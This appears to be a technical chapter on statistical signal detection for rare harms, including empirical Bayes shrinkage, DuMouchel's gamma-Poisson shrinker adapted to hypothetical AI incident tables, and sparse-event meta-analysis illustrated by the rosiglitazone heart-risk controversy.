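The remedy is the shrinkage that the insurers' analyst used, with the expected count in place of exposure. Suppose a cell has n reports and an expected count of m. The number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × m, where λ is the cell's unknown true ratio of reporting to expectation. A simplified version of the method gives every λ the same prior, Gamma(2, 2), which has a mean of 1. The posterior mean of λ is then (2 + n)/(2 + m).

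A cell with one report against 0.01 expected has a raw ratio of 100, but its estimate is 3/2.01 = 1.49. A cell with twenty reports against 2 expected has a raw ratio of 10 and an estimate of 22/4 = 5.5. The second cell ranks well above the first, as it should, because twenty people are unlikely to have reported the same thing by accident.

In their review, Tan and colleagues use a looser prior, Gamma(0.5, 0.5), for the first example and get 2.94. The table compares results under both priors at several counts.

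| Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Estimate with Gamma(2, 2) | Estimate with Gamma(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.49 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.43 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 5.50 | 8.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 8.50 | 9.57 |

The choice of prior hardly matters when there are 100 reports, but it doubles the estimate when there are four, and four reports of one harm would be a lot for most AI systems.

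### DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson shrinker

The statistician William DuMouchel developed a way to estimate the prior from the table itself. His *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) applies it to FDA reports on 1,398 drugs and 952 adverse events. Several FDA centres have since used an extended version, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, for routine screening. The basic method works as follows.

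**Expected counts.** If products and harms were unrelated, each product would receive every harm in the same proportion as the whole database. The expected count is then

m = (row total × column total) / grand total

For X, m is 200 × 48 / 4,200 = 2.29, so n/m is 3.5. The PRR was higher, at 4, because it leaves X's own reports out of the comparison, while m includes them.

**Strata.** X might receive many reports of bad medical advice simply because people use it for medical questions. The analyst can calculate m separately within groups of similar reports, called strata, and add up the results. Suppose 600 of the 4,200 reports come from health-related use, including 40 of the 48 reports of harmful medical advice, and 90 of X's 200 reports are also health-related. The expected count becomes

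90 × 40/600 + 110 × 8/3,600 = 6.0 + 0.24 = 6.24

and X's ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.3. Most of the apparent signal came from what people ask X about. For drugs the usual strata are age, sex and year of report. Setting and type of user probably matter more for AI. Year matters as well, because systems change so quickly, but dates are often poor: of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 865 have only the date on which a database listed them. Every extra stratum also makes the counts thinner.

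**Prior.** DuMouchel's prior is a mixture of two gamma distributions:

π(λ) = P × Gamma(λ; α₁, β₁) + (1 − P) × Gamma(λ; α₂, β₂)

Most product–harm pairs have a λ near 1, while a few have a much higher λ. A single gamma distribution cannot describe both groups well, but a mixture of two can, with one concentrated near 1 and the other covering the high values.

**Fitting.** The five unknown numbers P, α₁, β₁, α₂ and β₂ come from the data. For one gamma component, averaging the Poisson probability of n reports over all possible values of λ gives a negative binomial probability:

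f(n) = [Γ(α + n) / (Γ(α) × n!)] × [β/(β + m)]^α × [m/(β + m)]^n

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each cell's probability is P × f₁(n) + (1 − P) × f₂(n). The analyst multiplies these across all cells and has a computer search for the five values that make the product largest. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and they call a Bayesian method empirical Bayes when it estimates the prior from the same data. No formula gives the answer directly, and a search can stop at a merely local maximum, so Canida and Ihrie recommend trying several starting points.

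In the supplement data, 6.5% of the fitted prior's weight is on a component with a mean of 8.1, and the rest is on a component with a mean of 1.06.

**Posterior.** Each cell's posterior is again a mixture of two gammas, with n added to each α and m added to each β. The weight on the first component changes from P to

Q = P × f₁(n) / [P × f₁(n) + (1 − P) × f₂(n)]

For the vitamin report, Q is 35%. A single report where almost none was expected makes the high component more likely than it was before, but still less likely than the ordinary one.

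**Scores.** The empirical Bayes geometric mean, or EBGM, is the exponential of the posterior mean of ln λ. Very high possible values of λ raise it less than they would raise an ordinary mean. EB05 is the fifth percentile of the posterior, so the model gives a 95% probability that λ is higher. For the vitamin report, the high component has a geometric mean of 9.4 and the ordinary component 1.33, so the EBGM is 9.4^0.35 × 1.33^0.65, or about 2.63, compared with the original ratio of 3,356. EB05 is 0.52, so λ could easily be below 1.

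Another single report in the same data links the same product with asthma, with a raw ratio of 258 and an EBGM of 2.58. The two raw ratios differ thirteenfold, but the scores differ by only 2%, because once m is close to zero, reducing it further barely changes the posterior. By contrast, 16 reports of weight gain with a product called Reumofan Plus give a score whose tenth percentile is 17.2, the highest in the table.

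An AI database would have its own fitted prior, but the supplement prior can serve as an illustration. With that prior, X's 8 reports against 2.29 expected have an EBGM of about 2.5 and an EB05 of about 1.3, both well below its PRR of 4.

The FDA's white paper shows the same effect at different report counts. A pair with a single report and a ratio of 10,000 has an EBGM close to 1. An EBGM above 5 requires a ratio of about 10,000 with two reports, about 100 with ten, and about 10 with twenty. The single-report pair scores lower here than in the supplement data because the two tables have different fitted priors.

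Shrinkage cuts a huge table down to a size people can read. Szarfman, Machado and O'Neill (2002), in *Use of Screening Algorithms and Computer Systems to Efficiently Signal Higher-Than-Expected Combinations*, screened 1.2 million drug–event pairs without any exposure data. Only 3.4% of the pairs, about 41,000, met their cut-off of an EB05 of at least 2. Reviewers still had to sort these because the program couldn't distinguish new problems from those already on the label.

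DuMouchel's model filters out some real problems along with the noise. Canida and Ihrie cite an earlier comparison in which the PRR produced more false positives than DuMouchel's model but also more true positives.

### Newer methods and their test results

Since 2025, statisticians have published several successors to the gamma-Poisson shrinker. They mostly change where the prior comes from.

Two gamma components may be too few, because some pairs, such as a tablet and an injection-site reaction, are impossible and have a λ of zero, and true signals can differ greatly in strength. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection*, start with many gamma components (100 in their computations) and use a fitting procedure that removes unnecessary ones. They tested this and two other flexible priors on simulated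 tables modelled on FDA reports for six statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), with 1,000 tables per scenario.

The flexible priors were about as good as the older methods at finding signals, and more clearly better at estimating how strong a signal was. Nearly all the methods kept false discoveries below 5% of the pairs they flagged. DuMouchel's two-gamma prior missed somewhat more signals than the others when there were many true signals and many impossible pairs. However, the new models also used a new formula for expected counts, while the older models kept the usual one. In their 2025 paper, Tan and colleagues attribute much of the advantage for strong signals to that formula. The formula matters a great deal for AI data, and the next part explains it.

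A flexible prior can also give false precision in a small table. rOpenSci's *Introduction to pvEBayes*, a guide to free software for these models, fits one to 315 cells of statin data. Atorvastatin has 1,132 reports of acute kidney injury and pravastatin has 153. The model gives both drugs a 90% interval of 2.10 to 2.14, but chance variation in pravastatin's count alone would justify an interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.3. The narrow interval must come from the prior, which probably has a sharp peak near 2.12 that pulls both estimates toward it. An analyst with a table of this size should compare such intervals with a simple Poisson calculation before trusting them.

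*A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (Huang and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a model that shares information between drugs. The λ for a drug and a harm can come from a distribution specific to that drug or from one that all the drugs share, and the data determine how much weight each distribution gets. The estimates for a new statin with few reports can then draw on reports about older statins.

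The simulations varied how similar the drugs' patterns of harm were. With little similarity, the new method did about as well as the others or slightly better. With moderate similarity, it found up to twice as many of the true signals as they did. With high similarity, it found at least 70% of the true signals once λ reached 1.7, while the other methods found fewer than 70% even at λ = 3. The simulations made drugs similar by giving them signals for the same harms, which is the pattern the model can exploit, so these results show the gain under good conditions.

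On real statin data, the new method flagged 1,388 pairs, while the gamma-Poisson shrinker flagged 762. For lovastatin, one of the less used drugs, the new method flagged 90 and the shrinker flagged 30. Nobody knows how many of the extra pairs are real, though Huang and Chakraborty found published support for some of them. The new method also took about 48 minutes on a simulated table with 1,491 adverse events, while the shrinker took about a second.

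Drug history supports borrowing evidence from related products, up to a point. The statin cerivastatin left the US market within four years because of fatal muscle breakdown, and Huang and Chakraborty note that earlier experience with related statins helped people recognise the problem. But after the painkiller rofecoxib was found to cause heart problems, people also suspected the related drug celecoxib. A trial with about 24,000 patients eventually found that celecoxib's cardiovascular risk was comparable to that of ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen. Similarly, when AI systems share a base model, a harm in one is a good reason to check the others for it, but not enough to assume they have it.

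An estimate for one harm can also borrow from results for similar harms. In MedDRA, "eyelid oedema" and "periorbital oedema" are far apart, although both mean swelling around the eye. Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, gave each pair of terms a similarity score between 0 and 1. To assess whether a drug was associated with a harm, they built a prior from the same drug's results for similar harms, giving the most similar terms the most weight. They mixed this prior with a vague one centred on no association, which limits the error when the results for similar harms are misleading.

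Haguinet and colleagues tested the method on 69 new drugs by checking its results against later changes to the official labels. Borrowing by similarity found 57.0% of the harms that labels later listed, against 50.1% without borrowing, and found them five months sooner on average. It also raised more false alarms. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.246 with borrowing and 0.250 without, which implies that the share of flagged drug-harm pairs among those the labels did not later list rose from about 25% to 32%. The extra false alarms may be acceptable to someone who badly wants early warnings, but lowering the threshold of the old method would also have produced more warnings. Haguinet and colleagues cite a comparison across several databases in which the choice of threshold often mattered more than the choice of method.

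### A table of AI systems by type of harm

All the fits described so far use reports on medicines or supplements. The corpus of Allmendinger and colleagues is close to the table an AI analyst would need, since it codes each incident by type of harm and by company. But one company may have dozens of systems, so a signal for "Alphabet" would be of limited use. The counts below are hypothetical.

| System | Encouraging self-harm | Harmful medical advice | Data loss | Other harms | Total |
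|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 60 | 30 | 30 | 480 | 600 |
| Companion app | 12 | 1 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| Coding agent | 0 | 0 | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Health assistant | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| All other systems | 2 | 5 | 10 | 123 | 140 |
| Total | 75 | 40 | 60 | 825 | 1,000 |

Self-harm accounts for one in ten reports on the general chatbot, nearly one in eight on the companion app, and one in seventy on all other systems combined. Yet the usual calculation gives the companion app an expected count of 100 × 75/1,000 = 7.5 and a ratio of only 1.6. The chatbot's expected count is 45 and its ratio is 1.3, so neither system would attract much attention.

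Both results occur because the general chatbot contributes 60 of the 75 self-harm reports, so it largely sets the benchmark against which the analyst compares every product, including the chatbot itself. Drug-safety researchers call this masking. A product cannot have more reports of a harm than the whole database has, so its ratio n/m can never exceed the grand total divided by the product's own total. For the chatbot that limit is 1,000/600, or 1.67, so its ratio would fall short of the cut-off of 2 even if every self-harm report in the database concerned it.

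This problem affects the FDA's drug database much less. Humira, the product with the most reports in Lakhan's count, accounts for about 2% of them, so its ceiling is around 50. AI reports are probably far more concentrated, because a handful of chatbots and driver-assistance systems get most of the public's attention.

One remedy is to calculate expected counts from a reference group, using the new formula from the 2025 paper by Tan and colleagues. The analyst chooses a reference row and a reference column that should contain no signals, here "all other systems" and "other harms", and calculates

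m = (reference systems' reports of the harm × system's reports of other harms) / (reference systems' reports of other harms)

For the companion app and self-harm, this is 2 × 87/123 = 1.4. The next table compares both methods, using the simple Gamma(2, 2) prior for the shrunken estimates.

| System and harm | Reports | Expected, whole table | Ratio | Shrunken | Expected, reference group | Ratio | Shrunken |
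|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, self-harm | 60 | 45 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Companion app, self-harm | 12 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Coding agent, data loss | 20 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Health assistant, medical advice | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 19.7 | 2.7 |

When the reference group replaces the whole table as the standard, the two self-harm signals appear and the order of priorities changes completely. The general chatbot now comes first, instead of the health assistant, whose first place was based on four reports.

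But the new result depends on two reports of self-harm among the reference systems. If there had been four, the companion app's ratio would have been 4.2 instead of 8.5. Tan and colleagues justify their formula with a theorem that requires the reference cells to have an expected count of at least 4 and to be free of signals. Their review recommends building the reference group carefully, and for a study of five opioids they combined 1,200 other drugs into one. Few AI databases could supply a comparable reference group.

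Shared base models make it harder to choose a reference group. If an update to one base model made four insurers' assistants discourage urgent care, and the database contained only those four, every assistant would have the same raised share of such reports, so all the ratios would be about 1. The reference group should include systems built on other base models. Repeating the analysis without the largest product is an easy additional check.

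### Too few cells and categories that move

Most cells in DuMouchel's table held 0 or 1, but with 1.3 million cells and 4.9 million counts, it had plenty of data to estimate the five numbers in his prior. The hypothetical AI table has 20 cells. A table of the 328 companies in Allmendinger and colleagues' corpus by 24 types of harm would have 7,872 cells, more than four cells for each of the 1,901 incidents they could match to filings.

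Even a fairly large table can leave the prior uncertain. The supplement data had more than 13,900 product–event pairs, but the estimate of α₁ was 3.25 with a standard error of 2.28, and the estimated weight on the high component was 6.5% with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. EBGM scores are calculated as if such estimates were exact, so EB05 can be less conservative than it looks.

Empty cells also affect the fitted prior. Canida and Ihrie normally leave them out of the fit to save time. When they included these cells, the component with a mean of 8.1 disappeared, and the prior became a roughly even mixture of components with means of 0.9 and 1.4. Many cells in an AI table would be empty because the harm is impossible, such as the cell for car crashes caused by coding agents. In their review, Tan and colleagues recommend checking for excess zeros before using the two-gamma model.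 For AI, it seems better to remove the plainly impossible cells by hand, or to build separate tables for chatbots, vehicles and coding agents.

With so little data, an analyst is probably better off choosing a simple prior in advance and trying a second one. The health assistant has four reports against 0.4 expected, which gives a posterior mean ratio of 2.5 with a Gamma(2, 2) prior and 5.0 with Gamma(0.5, 0.5). The fifth percentiles are 1.1 and 1.8, so the reports would miss a cut-off of 2 under either prior, but they are still worth reading.

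The rows and columns of an AI table are also less stable than those of a drug table. A drug keeps its active ingredient for decades, while an AI product may change its model several times a year and its name nearly as often. If an analyst splits system X into four versions, each with 2 reports against 0.57 expected, the ratio is still 3.5, but the Gamma(2, 2) estimate drops from 2.3 for the whole system to 1.6 for each version. Inconsistent names split the counts in the same way. Canida and Ihrie warn that their software treats "drug1" and "Drug1" as different products, and AI reports often use the names of a company, an app and a model interchangeably.

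Broad harm categories also hide signals. If the analyst files harmful medical advice under "false or misleading information", X might have 60 such reports out of 200 and the other systems 1,000 out of 4,000. The PRR is then 1.2, and the eight reports that gave a ratio of 4 no longer stand out from complaints about invented quotations and wrong opening hours. The analyst should settle the list of systems and harms in advance, as with the case definition, and report how the leading results change under at least one other reasonable grouping.

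## Pooling one rare event across randomised trials

A single randomised trial seldom contains enough cases of a rare harm, so researchers combine several trials in a meta-analysis. For each trial they calculate a contrast between treated patients and controls, such as the ratio of their risks, and then average the contrasts. This differs from the insurers' example, where the analyst pooled the rates themselves.

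### Why the comparison stays inside each trial

Random assignment gives the two groups in a trial the same expected risk, including risk from causes that nobody has measured. Chance may still put more smokers in one group, but the confidence interval allows for that. Baseline risk can differ greatly between trials, because one may follow healthy 50-year-olds for six months and another may follow heart patients for three years. These differences don't bias the comparison as long as researchers compare each treated group with the controls from its own trial.

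A hypothetical pair of trials shows what happens otherwise.

| | Events among treated | Events among controls | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial, low-risk patients | 12 of 2,000 (0.6%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 1.5 |
| Long trial, high-risk patients | 15 of 500 (3%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 1.5 |
| Both added together | 27 of 2,500 (1.1%) | 22 of 1,500 (1.5%) | 0.74 |

The drug raises the risk by half in both trials, but it looks protective in the combined totals because most of the treated patients were in the low-risk trial and most of the controls were in the high-risk one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

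The FDA approved rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, in 1999 because it lowered blood glucose. The early trials were too small to show its effect on the heart. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, combined 42 trials and counted 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 controls. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, point out that adding up the patients across trials gives a slightly lower risk on the drug, 0.55% against 0.59%. Within trials, however, heart attacks were on average more common on the drug. Many trials had tested several doses, and Nissen and Wolski merged those groups, so the treated group was often much larger than the control group. Many of these unbalanced trials were also short and had few heart attacks, while one large trial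 contributed many heart attacks to the control total.

Such reversals are uncommon. Rücker and Schumacher found nine in 157 other meta-analyses, none statistically significant. But a less obvious version of the same mistake occurs in some modern models. The beta-binomial model lets the probability of an event vary between trials according to a beta distribution, and it can use trials with no events. Its standard form pools the control groups across trials before estimating the effect of treatment, which discards the information about which groups were randomised against each other. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (Mathes, Schulz and Kuss, 2026) compares this form with one that keeps each trial's two groups together. The two usually agreed in simulations, but the standard form tended to give implausible results when trial sizes differed widely, for instance with three trials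 of about 100 patients and one of 1,000. The standard form performed better when heterogeneity was extreme.

### Odds ratios when events are few

Most meta-analyses of rare harms use the odds ratio. If *a* treated patients have the event and *b* don't, and *c* controls have it and *d* don't, the odds ratio is (*a*/*b*)/(*c*/*d*). For rare events, it is almost the same as the ratio of risks.

Meta-analysts usually pool odds ratios by averaging their logarithms, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. In the handbook of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, the chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) advises against this for rare events. The variance formula assumes plenty of events, and neither the odds ratio nor its variance can be calculated if any cell in a trial's results table is zero.

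Peto's method avoids the problem by comparing O, the number of events in the treated group, with E, the number expected there if the drug had no effect. E is the trial's total number of events times the treated share of its patients. The short trial had 14 events and 80% of its patients were on the drug, so E is 11.2 and the excess is 0.8. In the long trial E is 11.7 and the excess is 3.3. The pooled estimate is

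log odds ratio = sum of (O − E) / sum of V

where V is the variance of O if chance alone divided the events between the groups. For a trial with N patients, n₁ treated, n₂ controls and m events,

V = n₁ × n₂ × m × (N − m) / [N² × (N − 1)]

The variance is 2.2 for the short trial and 7.6 for the long one. The pooled odds ratio is e^(4.13/9.83) = 1.52, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 2.85. The method still works when a cell is empty, since O can be zero.

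The Mantel-Haenszel method takes a different weighted average:

odds ratio = sum of (a × d/N) / sum of (b × c/N)

Here it gives 12.19/8.06 = 1.51. It fails only if the same cell is empty in every trial.

Citing simulations, Deeks and colleagues favour Peto's method when fewer than 1% of patients have the event, the two groups are of similar size and the effect isn't very large. For other sparse data, they prefer the Mantel-Haenszel method without corrections, logistic regression or an exact method.

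The "corrections" are small numbers, usually 0.5, that software adds to every cell of a table containing a zero. They make the arithmetic possible but can badly distort the result. Suppose a trial has 400 patients on a drug, 200 controls and no events. After the correction, its odds ratio is (0.5/400.5)/(0.5/200.5) = 0.50, as if the drug halved the risk. Deeks and colleagues describe an alternative correction that is larger in the larger group. In this trial, adding 2/3 to the treated cells and 1/3 to the control cells gives an odds ratio of exactly 1.

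### Trials in which nothing happened

Whether to include trials with no events in either group is an old argument. Suppose a drug multiplies the risk by θ. Given that a trial had Y events in total, each of them falls in the treated group with probability

n₁θ / (n₁θ + n₂)

The baseline risk has cancelled, much as exposure did in the proportional reporting ratio, so the information about θ comes from how the events divide between the groups. A trial with no events (Y = 0) provides no such information, so Nissen and Wolski could leave out six eligible trials of this kind without losing information about the ratio.

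In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) nonetheless wanted to use all the data. They found 12 eligible trials beyond the original 42, none with a heart attack or a cardiovascular death. Of the resulting 54 trials, 16, with 4,241 patients in total, had no heart attacks. The analysis included these 16 by using the difference in risk instead of the ratio, since the difference in such a trial is zero.

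Both sides have a point, because they are estimating different things. A trial with no events provides little evidence about whether a drug doubles a risk, but it shows that the risk is small, just as insurer A's clean record set an upper limit on its rate. An analyst estimating a ratio can leave these trials out, but one estimating the number of extra cases per thousand patients should keep them. Keeping them presents two practical difficulties. Deeks and colleagues warn that methods based on risk differences have wide intervals and little power when events are rare. Singh and Loke, in a reply that accompanies the paper by Friedrich and colleagues, object that a zero may mean either that no events occurred or that nobody reported them.

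Exact methods calculate probabilities directly instead of relying on approximations that need many events. *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data* (Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues, 2025) uses the division of events described above and also allows the effect to vary between trials. It measures the effect as the treated group's rate divided by the sum of the two groups' rates, so a drug that does nothing scores 0.5. For each candidate value of the average effect, a computer simulates how the observed events might have been split between the groups, under every plausible amount of variation between trials. The 95% interval includes each candidate for which results as extreme as the real ones occur at least 5% of the time under at least one of those amounts. For heart attacks on rosiglitazone, the interval is 0.51 to 0.82, which narrowly excludes 0.5. The estimate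 of 0.67 corresponds to about twice the risk, well above other estimates. The method gives equal weight to every trial with an event, so a small trial with one heart attack counts as much as a large one with dozens.

### How rosiglitazone crossed the significance line and back

Nissen and Wolski used Peto's method and found an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attack with rosiglitazone, with an interval of 1.03 to 1.98. The drug's worldwide sales had peaked at about $3.3 billion the year before. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the result led to hearings in the US Congress and an FDA safety alert. It also led to years of reanalysis.

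| Analysis | Odds ratio for heart attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski: Peto, 42 trials | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| The same, with interim results of a later trial, RECORD | 1.35 | 1.04 to 1.75 |
| Gronsbell and colleagues: Mantel-Haenszel, uncorrected | 1.42 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| Gronsbell and colleagues: Mantel-Haenszel, adding 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.92 to 1.65 |
| Gronsbell and colleagues: inverse variance with random effects, adding 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.91 to 1.67 |
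| Wallach and colleagues: patient-level data, 33 trials | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
| Wallach and colleagues: the same, plus 103 trials with summary data | 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.35 |

The drop from 1.42 to 1.23 comes from adding 0.5 to the cells of sparse tables, not from any new heart attacks. This correction biases results most towards making a drug look safe when the treated group is larger than the control group, as it was in most of these trials. The reanalyses that use it are the weakest.

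Friedrich and colleagues raised a better objection. In some of the trials, the control group took another diabetes drug, so rosiglitazone was not the only difference between the groups. Randomisation makes the comparison between the two regimens fair, but it doesn't isolate which part of a regimen caused the difference. The original p-values were 0.03 for heart attack and 0.06 for cardiovascular death. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference, the evidence of harm became stronger, with p-values of 0.01 and 0.03. When they instead used all 54 trials and the risk difference, the p-values were 0.06 and 0.16. Defensible choices of analysis could therefore put the p-value for either outcome above or below 0.05.

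The result also depended on how a case was defined. According to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, a separate 2007 meta-analysis of four longer trials found a risk ratio of 1.42 for heart attack, with an interval of 1.06 to 1.93. The meta-analysis counted only serious events in one trial and only events that led to hospital admission in another. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated the calculation with Nissen and Wolski's rules for counting events, and with only the heart attacks in RECORD that reviewers had confirmed, the p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.07.

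Singh and Loke, two of the researchers behind the four-trial analysis, replied that the direction of the estimates matters more than their exact p-values. They seem right, because the estimates in the table all lie above 1 and their intervals overlap heavily. The most contested result, 1.43, lies inside the patient-level interval of 0.92 to 1.51. The analyses differ in the size of the effect and in whether they can rule out no effect, but none of them suggests that the drug protects the heart. The possible harm was small in absolute terms. The stricter comparison by Friedrich and colleagues implies one extra heart attack for every 476 patients, with an interval from one in 244 to one in 10,000.

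Wallach and colleagues checked the counts against individual patients' records, which GlaxoSmithKline had made available for 33 trials with 21,156 patients. Earlier meta-analyses had used the company's summaries for 29 of those trials. The records contained more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of the 29, and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. The odds ratio for heart attack on rosiglitazone was 1.17, but for heart failure it was 1.54, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.09. For a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure and death, it was 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61). Adding up patients across the trials reverses the direction of this combined result, which is another case of Simpson's paradox, since 2.31% of all patients on rosiglitazone had one of these events, against 2.35% of all controls.

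European regulators suspended the drug in 2010. US regulators restricted it, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after a re-examination of RECORD, a long trial that the company had designed to study cardiovascular outcomes. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that RECORD found no increase in heart attacks and that an independent re-evaluation confirmed this. However, Wallach and colleagues note that many researchers criticised the trial's design and conduct.

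### One effect or a distribution of effects

Nissen and Wolski used a common-effect model, which assumes that the drug multiplies the odds of the event by the same amount in every trial. They justified the model with a test that found no significant heterogeneity, but with so few events such a test can easily miss real differences between trials. Gronsbell and colleagues point out that the trials varied in their doses, comparison drugs, eligibility rules and length.

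A random-effects model lets the effect differ between trials. Röver, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, use the following form:

log λ(treated, trial i) = log λ(control, trial i) + φᵢ

φᵢ ~ Normal(φ, η²)

Here λ is the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among patients who haven't yet had it, and φᵢ is the logarithm of the hazard ratio in trial i. The average effect is φ, and η measures how much the effect varies between trials. If η is zero, every trial has the same effect. The control hazards also have a distribution, so trials can differ in baseline risk. This is the kind of hierarchical model described for the insurers, applied to log hazard ratios instead of rates.

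The model also accounts for patients who leave early. In 66% of the 54 rosiglitazone trials that Röver and colleagues analysed, controls dropped out at a higher rate than treated patients. Researchers then had less time to observe heart attacks among the controls, so a simple count of patients makes the drug look worse. The model therefore uses five figures for each group: patients, patients with an event, drop-outs, deaths from the event and length of follow-up.

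Allowing for heterogeneity makes the trials' weights more equal. With a common effect, each trial's weight is roughly 1/s², where s is the standard error of its log ratio, so a trial with s = 0.2 counts 16 times as much as one with s = 0.8. With random effects, the weight is roughly 1/(s² + η²), where η is the standard deviation of the true log ratios across trials. If η is 0.4, the first trial counts only four times as much as the second. In the rosiglitazone data, the trials with large effects were mostly the big ones, so the random-effects estimates were somewhat lower and their intervals wider.

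### What the wrong assumption costs

Röver and colleagues tested both models on simulated drug programmes, each with six trials and 1,425 patients. They ran 1,000 simulations for each amount of heterogeneity and recorded the coverage, which is how often the 95% interval contained the true average effect. The next table gives their results with vague priors. Its second column shows the range that would contain 95% of the trials' true hazard ratios for each η. All columns except the last assume that the drug has no effect on average.

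| η | 95% of true ratios | Coverage, common effect | Coverage, random effects | False alarms, common effect | False alarms, random effects | Power to detect a ratio of 1.28, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 1 | 94.5% | 98.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 29.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 92.5% | 98.9% | 7.5% | 1.1% | 24.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 to 1.48 | 89.8% | 98.3% | 10.2% | 1.7% | 22.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.46 to 2.19 | 72.2% | 97.1% | 27.8% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
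| 0.8 | 0.21 to 4.80 | 45.9% | 97.2% | 54.1% | 2.8% | 7.0% |

With large heterogeneity, the common-effect model's 95% intervals contain the true effect less than half the time, and more than half of the simulations of a drug with no average effect wrongly show harm or protection. The random-effects model avoids this but misses many real harms. When the trials truly share one effect, its power is 29.0%, compared with 51.4% for the common-effect model. At the highest heterogeneity, it detects a real average increase only 7% of the time. The common-effect model's power there is 73.0%, but its false-positive rate is 54%, so a positive result is weak evidence of harm.

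Röver and colleagues recovered some of the lost power by adding control patients from 12 earlier trials. This raised the random-effects model's power from 29.0% to 47.5% when there was no heterogeneity, but coverage fell to about 92% at the highest heterogeneity.

The simulated event was common, which matters for anyone applying these figures to rare harms. A rough calculation shows why. If all trials have the same standard error s, a nominal 95% common-effect interval has a true coverage of

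P(|Z| < 1.96 / √(1 + η²/s²))

where Z is a standard normal variable. For rare events s is about √(1/a + 1/c). With 22 events in each group of each trial, s is 0.3, and if η is 0.4 the coverage is 76%, close to the simulated 72%. With two events in each group, s is 1 and the coverage is 93%. When each trial is nearly uninformative, the uncertainty from chance is so large that heterogeneity adds little to it.

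Deeks and colleagues consider heterogeneity secondary when data are sparse, because the first task is to find out whether there is any signal. Gronsbell and colleagues disagree. In their simulations, all five standard methods gave too many false alarms under high heterogeneity, and most got worse as the number of trials increased. But their "high" setting corresponds to an η of about 1.4 and their "moderate" one to about 0.6, both large compared with the values in the table above. They also drew trial sizes from the rosiglitazone data, which include a trial with more than 2,600 patients per group. At their event rate of 1%, that trial would have about 26 events per group, enough for heterogeneity to matter. The advice from Deeks and colleagues seems reasonable for a handful of tiny trials, but not when one or two large trials dominate the result.

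### Choosing a prior for heterogeneity

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior for η, and when there are few trials, the data can do little to correct a bad prior. Gronsbell and colleagues cite a survey of Cochrane reviews in which only 16% of the meta-analyses had four or more trials.

A common prior is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero. Halfnormal(0.5) has a mean of 0.40 and puts 95% of its probability below 0.98. Halfnormal(0.1) puts 95% below 0.2, which amounts to assuming that the trials nearly agree. Halfnormal(100) allows the trials to differ by almost any amount. When Röver and colleagues replaced Halfnormal(100) with Halfnormal(0.1), the interval for the average effect became 5.4% narrower for 54 rosiglitazone trials and 18.4% narrower for nine cancer trials.

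In the cancer trials, the conclusion depends on whether the model assumes the same effect in every trial. The trials all tested the same drug, but in six types of cancer and against different comparison treatments. In total, 84 of 3,175 patients on the drug had the harm, compared with 35 of 2,945 controls. Peto's method gives an odds ratio of 2.2 with an interval of 1.5 to 3.2, which excludes 1, but about half of the excess comes from a single trial with 31 events against 8. Röver and colleagues' common-effect interval for the hazard ratio also excludes 1, while their random-effects interval with a Halfnormal(0.5) prior includes it.

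That prior can also be too narrow. In simulations based on the cancer trials, the random-effects interval contained the true value 98.5% of the time without heterogeneity, but only 89.9% of the time when η was 0.8, twice the prior's mean.

With even fewer patients, the prior can largely determine the estimate. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis* (Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes, 2020) applied 12 priors to three trials of a treatment for a rare nerve disease. The trials had 36 patients in total; seven improved on the treatment and two on placebo. The estimated odds ratio ranged from about 10 to 26, depending on the prior.

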